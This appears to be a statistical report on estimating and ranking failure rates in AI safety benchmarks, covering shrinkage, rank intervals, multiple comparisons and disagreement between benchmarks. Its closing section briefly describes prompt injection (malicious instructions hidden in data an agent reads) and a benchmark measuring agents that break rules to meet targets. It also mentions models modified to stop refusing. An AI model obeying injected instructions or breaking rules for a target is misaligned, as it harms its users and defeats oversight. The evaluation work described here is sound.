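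Both solutions work only if the recorded characteristics account for the difference between the sample and the population. If prompt writers avoid a kind of attack that nobody has labelled or thought of, weighting cannot make up for its absence. Even a slight correlation between selection and the outcome can outweigh the benefit of a huge sample. In one example, a correlation of 0.005 makes a survey of 3 million people out of 300 million about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

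### Design-based and model-based statistics

Survey statisticians have long disagreed about what justifies an estimate. Design-based statisticians treat each true rate as a fixed number and rely on the random selection of the sample. Their 95% intervals should contain that number in 95% of repeated samples, whatever the pattern of rates across areas. Model-based statisticians rely on assumptions about how the true rates vary. These assumptions let them use data from one area to help estimate the rate in another, but can mislead them if wrong.

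Kawano, Li and Parker use a statistical model to produce their AI evaluation estimates but judge those estimates by design-based criteria. They argue that design-based intervals keep their meaning when AI systems and their users change. To show what happens without random selection, they sampled PRISM responses so that those users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as the others. The resulting bias didn't shrink as the sample grew, and the intervals' coverage fell far below 95%.

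The argument for model-based estimation is strong for safety benchmarks because most of them have no random sampling design to rely on. An evaluator can draw ten prompts at random from a pool of 88, but the draw then supports conclusions only about those 88. Applying even a raw failure rate to every request someone could write requires assuming that the pool is representative.

Random selection is still worth using where possible. Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed short tests by taking the most informative items first. The raw failure rate on such a test can be far from the rate on the full benchmark, because the selected items tend to be ones that some models pass and others fail.

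The Fay-Herriot estimate only partly protects against a bad regression. As a subdomain's sample grows, its sampling variance falls and the weight on the raw rate approaches 1, so errors in the regression eventually stop mattering. But in the example with the covariate, the raw rate would need about 450 items to reach a weight of 0.8. With ten items, the regression gets 92% of the weight, and design-based theory offers little protection if the regression is wrong. As with ordinary shrinkage, the combined estimates are therefore better for showing the general pattern across many subdomains than for making a decision about one dangerous subdomain.

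### Checking the estimates without the true rates

An evaluator can't choose the best method by comparing each method's estimates with the raw rates used to produce them. The raw rates would match themselves perfectly, and methods that preserve noise would look better than those that remove it.

Leaving out whole subdomains and predicting them avoids this, but it measures how well the regression works with no local data. The evaluator wants to know how well the regression works when combined with ten local items. Dong and Li show that checking against left-out subdomains can rank the methods in the wrong order.

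Data thinning splits each raw rate into two independent parts. For a thinning fraction ε, the evaluator draws a random number with mean εp̂_i and variance ε(1 − ε)*d*_i for fitting and keeps the remainder of p̂_i for testing. Dividing the first part by ε and the second by 1 − ε gives two unbiased estimates of the same true rate. The evaluator then estimates the fitted method's error by taking the average squared difference between the fitted estimates and the test values and subtracting the test noise, *d*_i/(1 − ε). In their data-thinning paper, Kawano and colleagues recommend an ε between 0.5 and 0.7, since smaller values favor overly simple models and larger ones leave too little for testing.

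The method assumes normal data with known variances, but failure counts are not normal and their variances must be estimated. A subdomain with a 0% failure rate has an estimated variance of zero, so both parts of its split are exactly zero and the test value is a copy of the other part. The results are also very noisy for small benchmarks. When an evaluator uses one even split to estimate the error of raw rates, the estimate's standard error with twelve subdomains is about 82% of the error being estimated, compared with 16% with 314 subdomains.

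Evaluators who have the item-level results can split the items instead. Dong and Li divide each area's sample into several folds, fit each method without one fold and compare its estimates with the raw rates in that fold. They then subtract the noise that the splitting adds. One bias remains because all the folds come from the same sample. If a subdomain's ten prompts happen to be easy, every fold will be easy as well. Dong and Li bound this bias and rank two methods only when their scores differ by more than the bound.

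That rule can be too cautious to use. When Kawano, Li and Parker tried it on PRISM, they could not rank any pair of methods with it. They therefore developed a correction for the remaining bias. With about 108 labels per group, the error estimated by the corrected score was only 1.07 times the chosen method's real error, while ordinary cross-validation overstated it fourfold. Choosing by either score led to about equally good methods, so the correction matters mainly for reporting how accurate the estimates are. With five folds, a ten-item subdomain would have two items per fold, and nobody has shown that the correction works with so few.

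Stein's unbiased risk estimate avoids splitting. *Assumption-Lean Shrinkage and Model Averaging for Spatial Parameters* (2026) uses it to average several shrinkage rules that differ in which areas they treat as related. This method also treats the measurements as normal with known variances, so it has the same difficulty with zero failures.

None of these checks can detect a bias that affects all of a benchmark's prompts. But an AI evaluator can write more prompts, whereas a census agency has to wait years for better data. For a benchmark the size of AIR-Bench, writing 90 new prompts in each of 20 randomly chosen subdomains would add 1,800 prompts, about a third of its present size. At a true failure rate of 15%, each new rate would have a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, precise enough to compare the methods across the 20 subdomains. If different people wrote the new prompts, the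 comparison would also show whether the original writers had made theirs too easy.

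## Ranking subdomains and models

A developer with a table of failure rates usually wants to know which subdomain to fix first, while a buyer wants to know which model is safest in a given subdomain. These rankings need different statistical tests because each subdomain has its own prompts, while models compared within a subdomain usually answer the same prompts.

Models are easier to compare when they answer the same prompts, because unusually hard prompts raise every model's raw failure rate. Suppose two models both have a true failure rate of 15%. The difference between their raw rates has a standard deviation of 16 points if each model answers its own ten prompts, and 11.3 points if both answer the same ten and their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

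McNemar's test, the standard paired test for pass-or-fail results, ignores items on which both models got the same label. Suppose that, on a ten-item test, model A fails 4 items that model B passes, and B fails none that A passes. If the models were equally safe, each of those 4 items would be equally likely to favor either model, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5^4, or 0.125. At least six such items are needed for a p-value below 0.05. A paired t-test on the same ten items gives 0.037 because it wrongly treats the average of ten pass-or-fail scores as normally distributed.

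### Why ranks are less certain than rates

A subdomain's rank depends on the estimated rates of all the subdomains, so noise in any of them can change it. In the twelve-subdomain example, comparing even the best and worst results, 0 and 4 failures out of 10, gives a Fisher p-value of about 0.09. That p-value assumes the pair was chosen in advance, but an evaluator who compares the best with the worst has picked the most extreme of 66 pairs. If every true rate were 15%, about 43% of tests would contain a pair at least this far apart.

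The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.00076 for 66 pairs. At that threshold, a subdomain with no failures would differ significantly only from one with at least 8 failures.

In a Bayesian calculation with the fitted beta-binomial prior, a subdomain with 4 failures has about a 91% chance of having a higher true failure rate than one with none. This doesn't contradict the p-value, which is calculated assuming that the two rates are equal, whereas the prior assumes that true rates have a standard deviation of 7 points. Under the same prior, the subdomain with 4 failures has only about a 31% chance of having the highest true rate of the twelve, because its rate would have to exceed all eleven others.

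### League tables of schools and surgeons

Statisticians argued about rankings of public services in the 1990s, when British governments began to publish league tables of exam results. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) analysed the A-level results of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier grades. In a random sample of 75 institutions, about two-thirds of all pairs were too close to tell apart. They concluded that a ranking might identify a few institutions at the extremes for further study, but couldn't support a definitive judgment on any institution.

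Their charts use intervals designed for comparing pairs, so that two institutions differ significantly only if their intervals don't overlap. When the standard errors are equal, each interval extends 1.39 standard errors from the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. Readers who apply the overlap rule to ordinary 95% intervals will miss some real differences.

They also examined death rates after heart bypass surgery for 17 of the 87 surgeons that New York State had named in a published table. When they estimated each surgeon's rate separately, they could confidently place only five surgeons in the top or bottom half of the ranking. With a multilevel model, they could place only two. The multilevel model made the rates more accurate but the ranks less certain, because shrinkage pulls estimates together more than it narrows their intervals. In the twelve-subdomain example, shrinkage reduces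 the distance between two estimates to 29% of the raw distance, but the standard deviation only to 54% of its raw value.

In one year, 46% of the New York surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other. Critics blamed the way the ranking adjusted for patients' risk, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was inevitable among surgeons with broadly similar results.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

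A *rank interval* is the range of ranks that the data can't rule out. With *K* subdomains, and rank 1 for the safest, an evaluator can build one by testing a subdomain against each of the others:

lowest possible rank = 1 + number of subdomains that are significantly safer,

highest possible rank = *K* − number of subdomains that are significantly less safe.

Each subdomain takes part in *K* − 1 comparisons, so the evaluator needs to control the chance of any false result among them. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/(*K* − 1), the next with α/(*K* − 2) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A 95% rank interval uses one-sided tests with α = 0.025 on each side.

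In the twelve-subdomain example, no comparison passes, and every subdomain has a rank interval from 1 to 12. The table shows what would happen if larger tests gave the same raw rates.

| Items per subdomain | Rank interval at a raw rate of 40% | Rank interval at a raw rate of 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 12 | 1 to 12 |
| 20 | 4 to 12 | 1 to 11 |
| 50 | 8 to 12 | 1 to 7 |

These intervals have marginal coverage, meaning each is valid for a subdomain chosen before the test. An evaluator who wants to describe whichever subdomain comes out worst needs simultaneous coverage, with one correction across all the pairs.

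When many models are ranked on few items, the test can be too small to separate any of them, whatever the results. If one of the 66 models on the AIR-Bench data page fails all ten items in a subdomain and another passes all ten, the one-sided paired p-value is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, the smallest that ten items can give. Holm's first threshold for 65 comparisons is 0.0004, so no result on ten items could separate any two of these models. With 18 independent items, one model would have to fail at least 12 that the other passes, even if the reverse never happened.

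Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, explain why the tests should compare models directly. A rank depends only on differences between models, so rank intervals built from a separate interval for each model can be too wide or misleading. They ranked models using human votes on pairs of responses, and let each model's rating vary with prompt length. For two example models, the rank intervals were narrow on short prompts and wider on long ones. When the data don't separate two models, their method leaves the two unordered.

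### Rank intervals for language models

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) applied Holm's method to language models and extended it to whole leaderboards. They first build a rank interval for each model on each task. They then take a low quantile of a model's lower limits across tasks and a high quantile of its upper limits, which gives a prediction interval for the model's rank on a new task of the same kind. In a safety benchmark, the tasks would be subdomains.

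They tested the method on simulated leaderboards with 10 or 30 models and 20 or 60 tasks. When some models were truly tied, the method's intervals for single tasks contained the true ranks 98.4% of the time, compared with 66.1% for ordinary bootstrap intervals. The bootstrap does worse because resampling treats a chance gap between tied models as real. Near-ties are common in safety tests, where several models may refuse almost everything in a subdomain, so ordinary bootstrap intervals are a poor choice for ranking models in those tests.

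The test on real data used 15 models' answers to MMLU's 57 subjects, with each question worded in 100 ways. The models fell into clear groups in high school macroeconomics but had no detectable differences in abstract algebra, even though each subject had at least 100 questions. On another leaderboard, for models that predict from tables of data, two models had identical prediction intervals even though one had wide rank intervals on most data sets and the other had narrow intervals on some and wide ones on others.

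The prediction intervals' guaranteed coverage can be low. In the MMLU example, Neuhof and Benjamini built the intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other 10, with settings that guaranteed only 45% coverage. Higher coverage requires more tasks. With twelve subdomains, if the separate intervals for each subdomain have 95% coverage, the method can guarantee at most about 80% coverage without the prediction interval including every rank.

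*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), by the same two researchers, showed how much rank intervals depend on what counts as one observation. They sampled 100 questions from each MMLU subject and compared the same average scores in several ways:

| Unit of comparison | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each question in each wording | 570,000 | All models clearly separated |
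| Wording, averaged over subjects | 100 | Similar to the first row |
| Subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | Intervals overlap, with three models possibly in fourth place |

Using only 57 wordings gave the same result as using 100, so the wider intervals for subjects weren't due to having fewer units. The models' relative performance varied more between subjects than between wordings. Within a single subject, it varied more between questions than between wordings.

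The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. To rank models on one subdomain, an evaluator should use items as units, since the ranking is meant to apply to other items of that kind. To rank them on kinds of harm that the benchmark doesn't cover, the evaluator should use subdomains. Counting every response as a separate unit supports conclusions only about the prompts already in the benchmark.

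Large tests have the opposite problem, because they can separate models whose scores hardly differ. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting an indifference margin, such as 2 percentage points, and counting a model as better only if its advantage significantly exceeds that margin. A safety evaluator would need to set the margin before seeing the results, and could use a smaller one for more severe harms.

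### The worst score is exaggerated

The subdomain with the highest raw failure rate probably has a high true rate, but chance has probably also raised its raw rate. Each raw rate is unbiased on its own, but the highest of twelve is too high on average. If true rates follow the distribution fitted to the twelve-subdomain example, the subdomain with the highest raw rate has an average raw rate of 39% and an average true rate of 22%. The subdomain with the lowest raw rate has an average raw rate of less than 1% and an average true rate of about 11%.

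If the developer retrained the model to fix its worst-scoring subdomain and the training had no effect, a retest with fresh prompts would still show an average improvement of 17 points in that subdomain. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warned of the same regression to the mean in schools and hospitals near the bottom of a league table.

Shrinkage corrects this bias if its prior is right. The shrunk rate of 22% after 4 failures is the average true rate among all subdomains with that result, so picking a subdomain because it ranked worst doesn't bias its estimate. The correction is only approximate when the prior is estimated from twelve subdomains.

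On a leaderboard, the same bias inflates the top model's score, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on 14 capability benchmarks. Their method repeatedly draws *m* of the benchmark's *N* tasks with replacement, where *m* is smaller than *N*, and ranks the models again. Each time, it records how far the new leader's score on the drawn tasks exceeds its score on the full benchmark. The average excess, multiplied by √(*m*/*N*) to adjust for the smaller samples, estimates how much the published winning score is inflated. Drawing fewer than *N* tasks makes the chance gaps between tied models small compared with the resampling noise, which avoids the ordinary bootstrap's problem with ties.

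On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%.

A tier is a group of models whose rank intervals share at least one rank. The top tier had 13 models with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals. The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks. It was largest on an instruction-following test with 50 tasks and 81 models, 19 of which were in the top tier.

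To check the correction, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the leader's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55 because most of the noise remained.

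The theory behind this correction assumes many tasks. If a model has no failures on ten items, every resample also has none, as with the ordinary bootstrap, so the method would correct little even though the zero may be mostly luck. Xu and colleagues caution that the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect when models differ by about as much as the noise. They estimate that halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks.

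### Ranks from the posterior

A Bayesian model can also estimate ranks directly. If rank *K* is the highest failure rate, the expected rank of subdomain *k* is

E(rank_k) = Σ P(*p*_k ≥ *p*_j | data), summed over *j* from 1 to *K*,

where the term for *k* itself equals 1. Laird and Louis developed this approach in 1989. In the twelve-subdomain example, with the fitted prior, the expected rank is 9.8 for the subdomain with 4 failures and 4.3 for each of the three with none. Expected ranks move toward the middle, 6.5 here, for the same reason that shrunk rates move toward the mean.

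Like shrunk rates, expected ranks keep the order of the raw rates when every subdomain has the same number of items. With unequal numbers, the three orders can all differ. This invented example uses the same prior:

| Subdomain | Failures | Raw rate | Shrunk rate | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 | 20% | 15.9% | 2.7 |
| B | 19 of 100 | 19% | 18.2% | 3.3 |
| C | 16 of 100 | 16% | 15.8% | 2.8 |
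| D | 5 of 100 | 5% | 7.0% | 1.1 |

A has the highest raw rate, but that rate is based on only five items, so shrinkage puts B first and A second. By expected rank, C ranks above A because A's true rate is slightly more likely to be below C's than above it, even though the chance that A's rate is very high raises its average.

In *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006) explain that ranking by raw estimates tends to push the noisiest units to the extremes, while ranking by test statistics tends to push the units with the most data there. Expected ranks minimize the average squared error in rank and also performed well by most of the paper's other standards. Even the best possible ranks can be poor, so Lin, Louis and colleagues recommend always reporting their likely accuracy.

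They also recommend ranking units by their probability of exceeding a cutoff when the aim is to find the worst few. If the cutoff is a true failure rate of 30%, subdomain A ranks first again, with about a 3% probability of exceeding it, compared with about 0.1% for B. An evaluator deciding where to write more prompts might reasonably start with A, while one looking for the highest typical failure rate would choose B.

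Shrunk rates also make subdomains look too similar. In the twelve-subdomain example, their standard deviation is about 4 points, compared with an estimated 7 for the true rates. Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, proposed estimates that aim to give good individual values, good ranks and a realistic spread. The method averages the subdomains' posterior distributions to estimate the distribution of the true rates. It then takes *K* evenly spaced percentiles of that distribution and assigns them to the subdomains in order of expected rank.

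For the subdomain with 4 failures, the triple-goal estimate is about 29%, between the shrunk rate of 22% and the raw rate of 40%. For the three subdomains with no failures, the triple-goal estimates average about 7%, compared with a shrunk rate of 11%. No set of estimates can be best for all three goals, so the triple-goal estimates have a somewhat larger expected squared error than the shrunk rates. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, argue that a single set of estimates that does well on all three goals is easier to communicate and more credible. That is a good reason to use triple-goal estimates in a chart of many subdomains, but they still depend on the fitted prior.

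### Do multilevel models make corrections unnecessary?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, argue that a multilevel model usually removes the need for Bonferroni, Holm and similar methods. Those methods leave the estimates where they are and widen the intervals. A multilevel model moves the estimates together, which reduces the *z* score of any difference (the difference divided by its standard deviation) by a factor of

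1/√(1 + σ²/τ²),

where σ² is the sampling variance and τ² the between-subdomain variance. This factor is the square root of the signal share, so in the twelve-subdomain example it is 0.54. The difference between 4 failures and none has a raw *z* score of about 2.5, which falls to about 1.4. When subdomains hardly differ, the factor approaches zero and few comparisons remain significant.

In simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, the true effects differed by less than the noise. Separate estimates produced at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. A multilevel model reduced the first figure to 5% and raised the second to 89%.

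Gelman and colleagues also reject the usual definition of a false positive, which assumes two groups are exactly equal. They would rather avoid getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly overstating its size. This seems right in most cases for safety subdomains, because two kinds of harm are unlikely to have identical failure rates.

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, tested the claim on 201,600 simulated data sets covering 2,016 combinations of sample size, number of groups and other conditions. They gave some groups equal means and counted how often a multilevel model found at least one false difference between them. The model did so more than 5% of the time in about 73% of the combinations. The problem was worse with more groups and with unequal sample sizes, both common in safety benchmarks.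 But the multilevel model never made such errors more often than separate estimates did.

They suggest using the strength of the model's pooling to decide whether to correct. Their index compares the effective number of parameters in the multilevel model with the numbers under no pooling and complete pooling. It runs from 0 (no pooling) to 1 (complete pooling), and they consider a correction unnecessary above about 0.65. For normal data, the index is roughly 1 minus the signal share. The twelve-subdomain example would score about 0.71 and need no correction. With 98 items per subdomain, it would score about 0.2, so an evaluator with plenty of data has more reason to correct than one with ten items.

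The two groups disagree partly because they count different errors. Ogle and colleagues count false differences between equal groups, whereas Gelman and colleagues mainly count differences with the wrong sign. A developer choosing which subdomain to work on first can use the multilevel probabilities, because confusing two nearly equal subdomains does little harm. A regulator who would penalize a company for ranking below its competitors has a stronger reason to limit false differences, and should set the acceptable error rate in advance.

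Neither approach accounts for comparisons that the evaluator made but did not report. Someone who tests several ways of dividing harms into subdomains and reports the one with the largest gap has made many more than 66 comparisons. *Duality between multilevel models and multiple comparisons adjustments* (2022) discusses a reanalysis of a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. According to the reanalysis, the original studies involved many implicit comparisons that their reports did not account for.

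## Telling a real weakness from noise

A model may score worst in a subdomain because of a real weakness, an unlucky set of prompts or a strict judge. The estimates and rank intervals above show how much chance could have contributed, but an evaluator needs new evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Four checks on a low score

Suppose fraud is the worst subdomain in the twelve-subdomain example, with 4 failures out of 10. If the ten prompts happened to be hard, newly written fraud prompts should give a lower failure rate. If the judge was too strict, another judge should pass some of the four responses. If the problem lies in how this benchmark's fraud prompts are written or graded, the model should do better on another benchmark's fraud category. A real weakness also tends to have a pattern that explains it, such as the model failing whenever a request is part of a story.

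Changing the judge is the easiest check because it needs no new responses, and with only ten responses a person can read them all. New items take more work, but they are the only check for an unlucky choice of prompts. They should cover separate ideas, and their writers should preferably not know which of the old prompts failed. Otherwise they may write close copies of those prompts, and the retest will measure the failure rate on the copies instead of on the subdomain.

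Patterns need care because people can find one in almost any four failures. Suppose five of the ten fraud prompts are framed as fiction, and all four failures are among those five. If the framing made no difference, this would happen in 5 of 210 possible arrangements, or 2.4% of the time. But an evaluator who looked at ten unrelated features of the prompts would have about a 21% chance of finding at least one pattern this strong. It is better to test the pattern on new pairs of prompts that differ only in the framing.

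### Retesting the worst subdomain

Suppose the evaluator writes 50 new fraud prompts, and the model fails *x* of them. With the beta-binomial prior fitted earlier, the combined estimate is

(3.7 + 4 + *x*) / (24.4 + 60).

The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Failures on 50 new items | Rate on new items alone | 95% Wilson interval | Combined estimate | 95% interval with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
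| 9 | 18% | 10% to 31% | 20% | 12% to 29% |
| 20 | 40% | 28% to 54% | 33% | 23% to 43% |

With 9 failures, there is little reason to think fraud is a real weakness, since a subdomain with a true failure rate of 15% would have 9 or more failures in about a third of such retests. With 20 failures, the weakness is almost certainly real, since a subdomain with that 15% rate would have 20 or more failures fewer than twice in 100,000 retests.

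The new items alone give an unbiased rate, because the evaluator chose the subdomain before seeing them. Adding the counts (24 failures out of 60) would bring back some of the selection bias from the first test. The combined estimate corrects for that bias if the prior is right, but it also pulls a real outlier toward the average. A regulator who cares only about fraud should therefore use 40% rather than 33%.

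It helps to decide before retesting what result would confirm a weakness. The next table gives the chance of confirming one with each of two different retests.

| True failure rate | 4 or more failures on 10 new items | 13 or more failures on 50 new items |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 35% | 78% |
| 40% | 62% | 99% |

A second set of ten items would miss a true failure rate of 30% about two times in three, so failing to confirm a weakness with so few items is only weak evidence against it. An evaluator should also retest some of the best-scoring subdomains, since a perfect score may have been luck.

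### Weak spots in AIR-Bench

Zeng and colleagues use their narrow categories to find weak spots that don't show up in broader ones. Within self-harm, models generally refused fewer requests about cutting than about suicide or eating disorders. Within hate speech, all the models refused most requests that targeted people for their age, but many had low refusal rates for requests that targeted people for their gender, occupation or genetic information.

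Such findings come from 22 models, but all 22 answered the same few prompts in each category, so a single unusual prompt can skew the average. If one of six base prompts about cutting reads like a request for first aid, most models will answer it, and the average refusal rate will drop by up to 17 points.

Let *v* be the variance of a single score, *n* the effective number of items, *J* the number of models, and ρ the correlation between two models' scores on the same item. The sampling variance of the average over all the models is

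(*v*/*n*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*].

Adding models shrinks only the second term. Suppose ρ is 0.3, the average failure rate is 30%, and a category's 18 prompts carry as much information as 7.5 independent ones, as estimated earlier. The standard deviation is then 16.7 points for one model's failure rate and 9.6 points for the average over 22 models. If each model had answered its own set of prompts, the average's standard deviation would be only 3.6 points. The average failure rates for cutting and suicide would have to differ by about 27 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and even an unlimited number of models would lower that only to about 25.

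The judge could also contribute to the gap, because each category has its own grading instructions. GPT-4o wrote about 70% of the final instructions and people edited the other 30%. Small differences between the instructions for cutting and those for suicide would affect every model's score. An evaluator could check this by grading both sets of responses with the same instructions.

Item-level results make a better test possible. Stanford's data page for the benchmark of Zeng and colleagues has them for 66 models, but it lists 7,723 items instead of the original 5,694, so a user should first work out which items match the original set. Averaging the results for each base prompt and its rewordings over all the models then gives one number per idea. With six ideas about cutting and six about suicide, there are 924 ways to divide the twelve numbers into two groups of six, and the evaluator can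 count how many give a gap between the groups at least as large as the real one. Leaving out one idea at a time would show whether a single unusual idea is responsible for the gap.

Zeng and colleagues also report gaps in single models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was strong on automated decisions overall but weaker on decisions about who is eligible for education, and Claude 3 Haiku was weaker on political advertisements than on other kinds of political persuasion. Testing 22 models on 314 categories gives 6,908 combinations, so a one-in-a-thousand chance result should appear about seven times. These gaps are worth retesting, but they aren't yet established weaknesses.

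The evidence is much stronger for the benchmark's broadest finding, that all the models did poorly on advice in regulated industries such as medicine, law and finance. Even the Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of these requests, while the best models refused 89% of prompts overall. This third-tier category probably has over a hundred prompts, and noise could not explain so large a gap. The low refusal rate may not be a safety weakness, however, because many people want medical or legal information for good reasons, and the grading rule fails a detailed answer even if it carries a disclaimer.

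Two later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused under 10% of requests about military uses and warfare. Zeng and colleagues connect this to OpenAI's removal of that category from its usage policy in January 2024, but the first of these versions came out in November 2023, before the removal. The average refusal rate across all the categories in OpenAI's policies also fell, from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest, so a general loosening could explain the low rates just as well.

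### Five benchmarks and five scorers

A weakness that appears on one benchmark may disappear on another because the prompts or the grading differ. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated these two causes by having 13 open models answer each prompt from five benchmarks once, then grading every response with all five benchmarks' scorers. A scorer here includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for an unsafe response. The harm categories in all five benchmarks come from AI companies' usage policies. Three of the models were "abliterated", meaning modified to stop them refusing.

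On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the scorer that comes with them rated 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their model rankings because it rated nearly everything unsafe.

The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points when the scorer changed and 9.9 points when the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Still, 15.5 points is more than the 11-point standard deviation expected from chance in a ten-item subdomain with a 15% failure rate, so it is worth trying a different scorer before writing new prompts.

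Model rankings were much more stable at the top and bottom than in the middle. Gemma-2-IT stayed among the three safest in every condition, and two of the abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 ranks, and two others, fine-tuned for medicine and finance, each moved across six.

Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. For each category, the table shows how well model rankings matched across benchmarks and how well they matched the rankings for other categories within the same benchmark.

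| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

If a category measures something distinct, the first correlation should be higher than the second. Four of the study's ten categories passed, all by small margins that mean little with 13 models. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.95, and one of 0.29 has an interval of about −0.3 to 0.7. The abliterated models probably raise the correlations too, since nearly any benchmark separates them from cautious models.

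JailbreakBench has only ten prompts per category, so noise may have lowered some of the correlations, but it is unlikely to explain all the low figures. Privacy scores correlated 0.69 with other categories in the same benchmark, which they couldn't do if they were mostly noise. The benchmarks may define privacy differently, since Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories only by their labels. They found that the prompts scorers disagreed on most included requests such as how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalized any substantial explanation, while others penalized only step-by-step help.

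A second benchmark is a useful check on a low fraud score. For privacy, a good score on a second benchmark doesn't rule out a weakness, and the evaluator should compare the two benchmarks' prompts and grading rules before drawing a conclusion.

### How large a gap does noise produce?

The gap between a model's best and worst categories is another common sign of weakness. If *k* categories have the same true failure rate *p* and *n* independent items each, the expected gap between the highest and lowest raw rates is roughly

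*d*_k × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *d*_k is the expected distance between the highest and lowest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 2.3 for 5 categories, 3.4 for 14 and 3.6 for 18.

*aiXamine* lists the number of prompts and categories in each of its tests, so the formula can be applied to them. The failure rates in this table are assumptions. For XSTest, a failure means refusing a harmless request.

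| Test | Categories | Prompts per category | Assumed failure rate | Expected gap from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety) | 5 | 151 | 5% | 4 points |
| Simple Safety Tests | 5 | 20 | 5% | 11 points |
| CatQA | 14 | 39 | 5% | 12 points |
| XSTest | 18 | 25 | 20% | 29 points |

At a 5% failure rate, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 8 points across the eight safety-alignment tests that have categories. The observed average was 16.8 points. Independent sources of spread add as variances, so removing the noise would reduce the gap by only about 2 points, to √(16.8² − 8²) ≈ 15.

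For jailbreaks, the average gap was 47 points. Even if each of the ten attack styles had only 52 prompts and a 50% failure rate, noise alone would produce a gap of about 21 points, and removing it would still leave about 42. The paper's general conclusion that safety varies by category is therefore well supported. But the average gap doesn't show which category is weak in a particular model, and with only 20 prompts per category, one could easily look worst by chance.

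Some individual results pass this check. Grok 3 scored above 90 in two of WildGuard's five safety categories and below 70 in the other three. With about 151 prompts per category, the difference between scores of 90 and 70 is more than four times its standard error.

The paper's check on its judge is weaker evidence about individual categories. A second judge's scores had a correlation of 0.985 with the originals, but both sets of scores were for whole services, such as jailbreak robustness or privacy. Those scores range so widely that two judges could agree closely on them and still disagree about one category.

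### Agent benchmarks that disagree

AI agents use tools and take actions, so their benchmarks cover different risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four agent benchmarks. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench measures how often agents break rules to meet a target.

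Model rankings differed across the benchmarks. Grok 4.20 had the highest unsafe rate on AgentHarm (74%) and ODCV-Bench (67%), but the lowest on AgentDojo (40%). Claude Opus 4.6 had unsafe rates of 6% on AgentHarm, 12% on ODCV-Bench and 100% on AgentDojo. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when rankings match perfectly, was 0.10. Four random rankings would average about 0.25, so the low figure partly reflects rankings that ran in opposite directions.

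Within AgentDojo, the rankings were much more stable. AgentDojo places agents in several simulated workspaces, such as banking and travel, and Li and colleagues ran 50 attacks in each. Rank correlations between four of the workspaces ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. A fifth workspace agreed less well with the others, but only five models completed it.

AgentDojo's ranking therefore holds for new items, at least those of the same design. The disagreement across benchmarks is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because a model can resist harmful requests from its user and still obey instructions hidden in a web page. InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the 11 models used to calculate *W* never failed on it and the other failed once in 50 cases.

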